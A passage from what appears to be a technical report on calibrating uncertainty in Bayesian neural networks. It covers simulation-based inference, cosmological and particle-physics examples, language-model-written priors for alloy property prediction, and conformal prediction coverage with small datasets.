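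Delaunoy and colleagues also tried T = 0.01, multiplying only the KL penalty by T. This is like counting each simulation 100 times under the same weight prior. The networks learned faster but were sometimes overconfident, though less so than ordinary networks. They advise raising T if the network is overconfident and lowering it if the predictions are poor, which requires enough test simulations to detect either problem.

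On SLCP, they also compared the tuned prior with independent Gaussian priors after training. An independent Gaussian could come close to the tuned prior, but only with a carefully chosen scale. Unsuitable scales gave bad calibration at small budgets or stopped the network from learning.

The original paper concluded that the method "consistently yields conservative posterior approximations". *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, is more cautious. It describes the coverage measure as positive "or only slightly negative", says there is no theoretical guarantee against overconfidence, and warns that the networks may need orders of magnitude more simulations to match the predictive power of ordinary ones.

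According to the thesis, coverage also depends on how scientists express a parameter. If θ has a standard Gaussian distribution, its smallest 95% region runs from −1.95 to 1.95. The smallest 95% region for exp(θ) runs from 0.03 to 5.23, which corresponds to a different range of θ. Both regions have correct coverage if the posterior is exact, but an approximate posterior can look underconfident on one scale and overconfident on the other.

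### A cosmological example

The most realistic test used the Quijote simulations, which trace the distribution of matter in the universe. Generating 44,100 of them took more than 35 million CPU hours, or about 800 hours each. Delaunoy and colleagues used 2,000 of them, up to 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. From 24 numbers describing how galaxies cluster at different distances, the network inferred the density of matter and the strength of its fluctuations.

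A single ordinary network could be overconfident when trained on few simulations. The Bayesian network was conservative, gave the true parameters a higher density, and was calibrated and informative with only a few hundred simulations. With 200 test cases, the measured coverage of a correct 95% region has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the test can detect large coverage errors but not small ones.

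The results on simulated galaxies are weaker evidence for the tuned prior than for Bayesian networks in general. Reasonable predictions required a temperature below 1, and the temperature used was T = 0.01, so 200 simulations counted as 20,000 and the prior had correspondingly less influence. The calibration argument for T = 1 doesn't apply in that setting. The test universes also came from the same simulator as the training universes, so coverage on them would not reveal whether the simulator misrepresents real galaxies.

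### Weight uncertainty that grows with the data

Two 2026 studies varied the number of training examples in networks for chemistry and physics, and both found behaviour that looks odd at first. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) predicted molecular properties with graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and bonds as links. The earlier layers turned each molecule into 64 numbers, called features, and the output layer computed a weighted sum of them. Only the output layer was Bayesian. Its 64 weights had Gaussian priors with a scale of 1 and a mean-field posterior.

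The main dataset contains 13,962 measurements of how molecules divide between oil-like and watery liquids. As the share used for training rose from 1% (a little over 100 molecules) to 20% (more than 2,000), the average standard deviation of the output weights increased from 0.05 to 0.11, while prediction error and predictive uncertainty both fell. Five other molecular properties showed the same pattern, with 30 training runs for each setting.

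The formula for the predictive variance of a mean-field output layer explains how this can happen:

Var f(x) = z₁²s₁² + … + z₆₄²s₆₄²

Here zⱼ is feature j and sⱼ is the standard deviation of its weight. Suppose there are two features, both equal to 1, and both weights have a standard deviation of 0.05. The prediction then has a standard deviation of 0.071. With about three times as much data, the earlier layers might put all the information into the first feature, giving it a value of 1.41 and the second a value of zero. The first weight's standard deviation falls to 0.02. The data no longer inform the second weight, so it returns to its prior standard deviation of 1, where its KL penalty is zero. The average standard deviation of the weights has risen from 0.05 to 0.51, but the prediction's standard deviation has fallen from 0.071 to 0.028.

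Here a feature near zero lets the output weight return to the prior, whereas in the pruned hidden units described earlier, an output weight near zero let the incoming weights return. The rise that Choi and colleagues measured could come from only four of the 64 weights returning to the prior. They found that features shifted towards low-variance weights as data accumulated, and that penalties designed to prevent this raised the error and the predictive uncertainty. The penalties also changed the features in other ways, so Choi and colleagues do not claim that this shift is the only cause.

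Narrowing the prior shrank the weights' standard deviations, as expected, but it increased the error and the predictive uncertainty, and below a prior scale of about 0.01 the model broke down. A narrower prior would reduce the uncertainty if the features were fixed, but these features can grow, and making them 100 times larger cancels a prior that is 100 times narrower. The rest of the network can therefore undo much of the prior's intended effect, until the prior is so narrow that training cannot make the features large enough to compensate.

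These results do not show whether the predictions were calibrated. Choi and colleagues also trained networks with a reward for using low-variance weights, but reported their ECE only relative to that of the standard network. ECE was largely unchanged on the main dataset and slightly worse on some others. The reward made uncertainty follow the local density of the training data more closely, which may help to choose the next experiment but doesn't show that the intervals have the right width.

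### Larger networks with more uncertainty

In *Know What You Don't Flow*, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026) studied networks that generate artificial particle collisions. Their Bayesian normalizing flow turns simple random numbers into collision events and gives the probability density of each event. The epistemic uncertainty of this density is its spread over sampled weights. They fitted the flow with mean-field VI and a prior scale of 1.

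Two flows were trained on sets of 2,500 to 2.4 million collision events that produce a pair of top quarks. One had 256 units per hidden layer and 6.4 million parameters, and the other had 64 units and 1.3 million parameters. On small training sets the larger flow gave higher uncertainty, although both were trained on the same data. At around 100,000 events the two behaved alike.

Butter and colleagues attribute the difference to weights that the data don't inform, whose means go to zero and whose widths return to the prior's. With 2,500 events, the larger flow has about 2,600 parameters per event and the smaller one about 500. The same effect raised the mean-field variance in the earlier linear example when weights were added. The function prior may also contribute. With unit-variance weights, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 256 units multiplies the prior variance of a ReLU network's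 output by four per layer, so exact inference might also give the larger flow more uncertainty. Comparing the two flows can't separate these causes without an accurate sampler.

The graph networks could route information around weights with wide distributions, because the layers that produced the features were not random. In these flows, randomness from the weights that the data did not inform reached the predictions.

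In a two-dimensional toy problem, the learned uncertainty was almost the same for prior scales from 0.01 to 1,000. A prior should matter little in this problem, because the usual training set has 300,000 events, about 14 for each trainable parameter, and the density is simple. It rises linearly along one coordinate and is flat along the other, and the two coordinates are independent. The result does not carry over to a network with millions of parameters trained on 2,500 events.

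In the same toy problem, the uncertainty was proportional to one over the square root of the number of events, from 125 to 512,000 events. Butter and colleagues take this as the correct scaling for uncertainty caused by limited data. The check is useful, but an uncertainty three times too small at every sample size would scale the same way. Measuring coverage of the true density, which is known for the toy problem, would be a stronger test.

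### Alloys with 5 to 20 labels

*Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (Alvi and Arróyave, 2026) is the study closest to this report's example of an alloy laboratory. Alvi and Arróyave predicted the stiffness, strength and hardness of real alloys from their composition, using five datasets of 152 to 722 alloys and training on as few as five alloys. They mainly asked whether a language model can supply prior knowledge by writing all the weights of a small network from a description of the task, without seeing any labels.

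The written network, with its output rescaled, served as the mean function of a Gaussian process. One version fitted the scale and offset to the labels and then treated them as known. The other averaged over the uncertainty in both. The last column gives the rank correlation between predictions and measurements, which is 1 for a perfect ordering.

| Labels | Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Rank correlation |
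|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gaussian process, constant mean | 76% | 0.34 |
| 5 | Written network as mean, fitted scale | 63% | 0.64 |
| 5 | Written network as mean, scale averaged over | 79% | 0.68 |
| 20 | Gaussian process, constant mean | 68% | 0.58 |
| 20 | Written network as mean, fitted scale | 66% | 0.70 |
| 20 | Written network as mean, scale averaged over | 69% | 0.70 |

All of the models were overconfident, including the plain Gaussian process, whose inference is exact once its settings are fixed, so overconfidence on small datasets is not limited to neural networks. A likely cause is that the Gaussian process's settings were fitted to the same few labels, as in the earlier example where a prior scale fitted to two measurements gave 49% coverage. For the plain Gaussian process and the version that averaged over the scale, coverage also fell as the number of labels rose from 5 to 20,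 which a wrong likelihood could explain. The models had only each alloy's composition, but alloys with the same composition can differ in strength because of how they were processed.

Alvi and Arróyave found that the network written by the language model worked well as a prior mean for Bayesian neural networks but badly as the centre of a weight prior. When it served as the mean and the Bayesian network learned the remaining error, the rank correlation of Monte Carlo dropout rose from 0.54 to 0.65. Starting training from the written weights helped a deep ensemble a little (0.50 to 0.58), did nothing for dropout and slightly hurt HMC. Centring a Gaussian weight prior on the written weights lowered the rank correlation of HMC from 0.45 to 0.21. A typical written network uses five or six of its 16 hidden units, with large weights, and leaves the rest at zero. A prior with a scale of 1 around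 those weights holds the unused units near zero, so the Bayesian network can't easily learn anything the language model left out.

Coverage also varies between studies of Bayesian networks. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) used Markov chain Monte Carlo to fit such networks to ten functions that stand in for expensive simulators. The networks' 90% intervals covered only about 55% of the outcomes, compared with 91% in the sampling study with 752 weights described earlier. Each problem had only 20 test points, which shared one fitted posterior, so their errors are not independent. Even so, 55% is too low to attribute to the small test set alone, and the result doesn't show which part of the model was wrong.

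### Conformal prediction as an alternative

Conformal prediction corrects intervals without relying on any prior. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, one trains a model on part of the data and measures its absolute errors on n held-out calibration examples. The 95% interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus the error ranked 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so the interval contains the outcome at least 95% of the time.

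That guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) criticizes it because a hospital calibrates its model once and then uses it on many patients, so its coverage depends on that one calibration set. The table gives the standard result for 95% intervals, assuming no two errors are equal.

| Calibration examples | Average coverage | Chance that actual coverage is below 90% |
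|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 19 | 100%, with infinitely wide intervals | 0% |
| 19 | 95.0% | 13.5% |
| 50 | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 95.0% | 0.4% |

With 50 alloys, a laboratory would have to set aside at least 19 for calibration. With the 5 or 20 labels of Alvi and Arróyave, split conformal prediction isn't a realistic option. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also finds that coverage varies widely when the calibration set is small, and proposes a stricter choice of error that gives a more useful guarantee. Such guarantees need more data, since being 90% sure that the actual coverage is at least 95% requires at least 45 calibration examples, even when using the largest error.

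*Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) compared Bayesian and split conformal prediction on 569 breast cancer cases, using a Bayesian logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. For each patient, the model gave a set of possible diagnoses that should contain the right one 80% of the time. Over 50 random splits, the Bayesian sets covered 98.9%, well above the target. The split conformal sets covered 80.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Theory predicts a standard deviation of about 5.0 points, from 4.0 for the roughly 100 calibration cases and 3.1 for the roughly 170 test cases, combined in quadrature.

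The comparison does not support the paper's conclusion that Bayesian intervals are unreliable without conformal calibration. There are only two possible diagnoses, and the Bayesian sets contained 1.05 on average, so about 5% of patients received both and the rest received one. Giving every patient only the most probable diagnosis would still have been right at least 93.8% of the time. No method that gives every patient a sensible diagnosis can have coverage as low as 80% here. The conformal sets reached 80% by giving no diagnosis to at least 19% of patients, which doesn't help a doctor.

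A second medical study found a real failure with a simple explanation. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) used a Bayesian random forest on hospital data, with an outcome measured in days. Its Bayesian intervals covered only 14.1% of outcomes, while a conformal method that used the Bayesian uncertainty to vary the interval width covered 94.3%. The Bayesian intervals were 0.75 days wide, which matches a standard deviation of 0.19 days, the model's average uncertainty before recalibration. Isotonic recalibration raised that uncertainty to 2.71 days and cut the ECE from 2.52 to 0.037 days. The original intervals probably left out most of the variation between patients, so ordinary recalibration would have fixed most of the problem.

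For simulators, whether conformal prediction is a useful alternative to a cautious weight prior depends on how many simulations scientists can run. Delaunoy explains that they can apply it to the regions of θ by using held-out simulations for calibration. In the cosmological example, the 200 test simulations would typically have been enough to bring the coverage of 95% regions to within about 1.5 percentage points of the nominal level, but would have taken about 160,000 CPU hours. With only ten simulations in total, split conformal prediction can't produce a useful 95% region. Even with enough simulations, it guarantees coverage only on average over observations, not for the one universe that astronomers observe, so the regions can be too small for some universes and too large for others.

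Conformal prediction also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. In one test by Alvi and Arróyave, the model learned from known crystals, with stiffness values from quantum-mechanical calculations, and then had to predict the stiffness of new crystals proposed by a generative model. The reference values for the new crystals came mostly from a different, machine-learned method. Errors on held-out known crystals would not have given the right interval width for the new ones.
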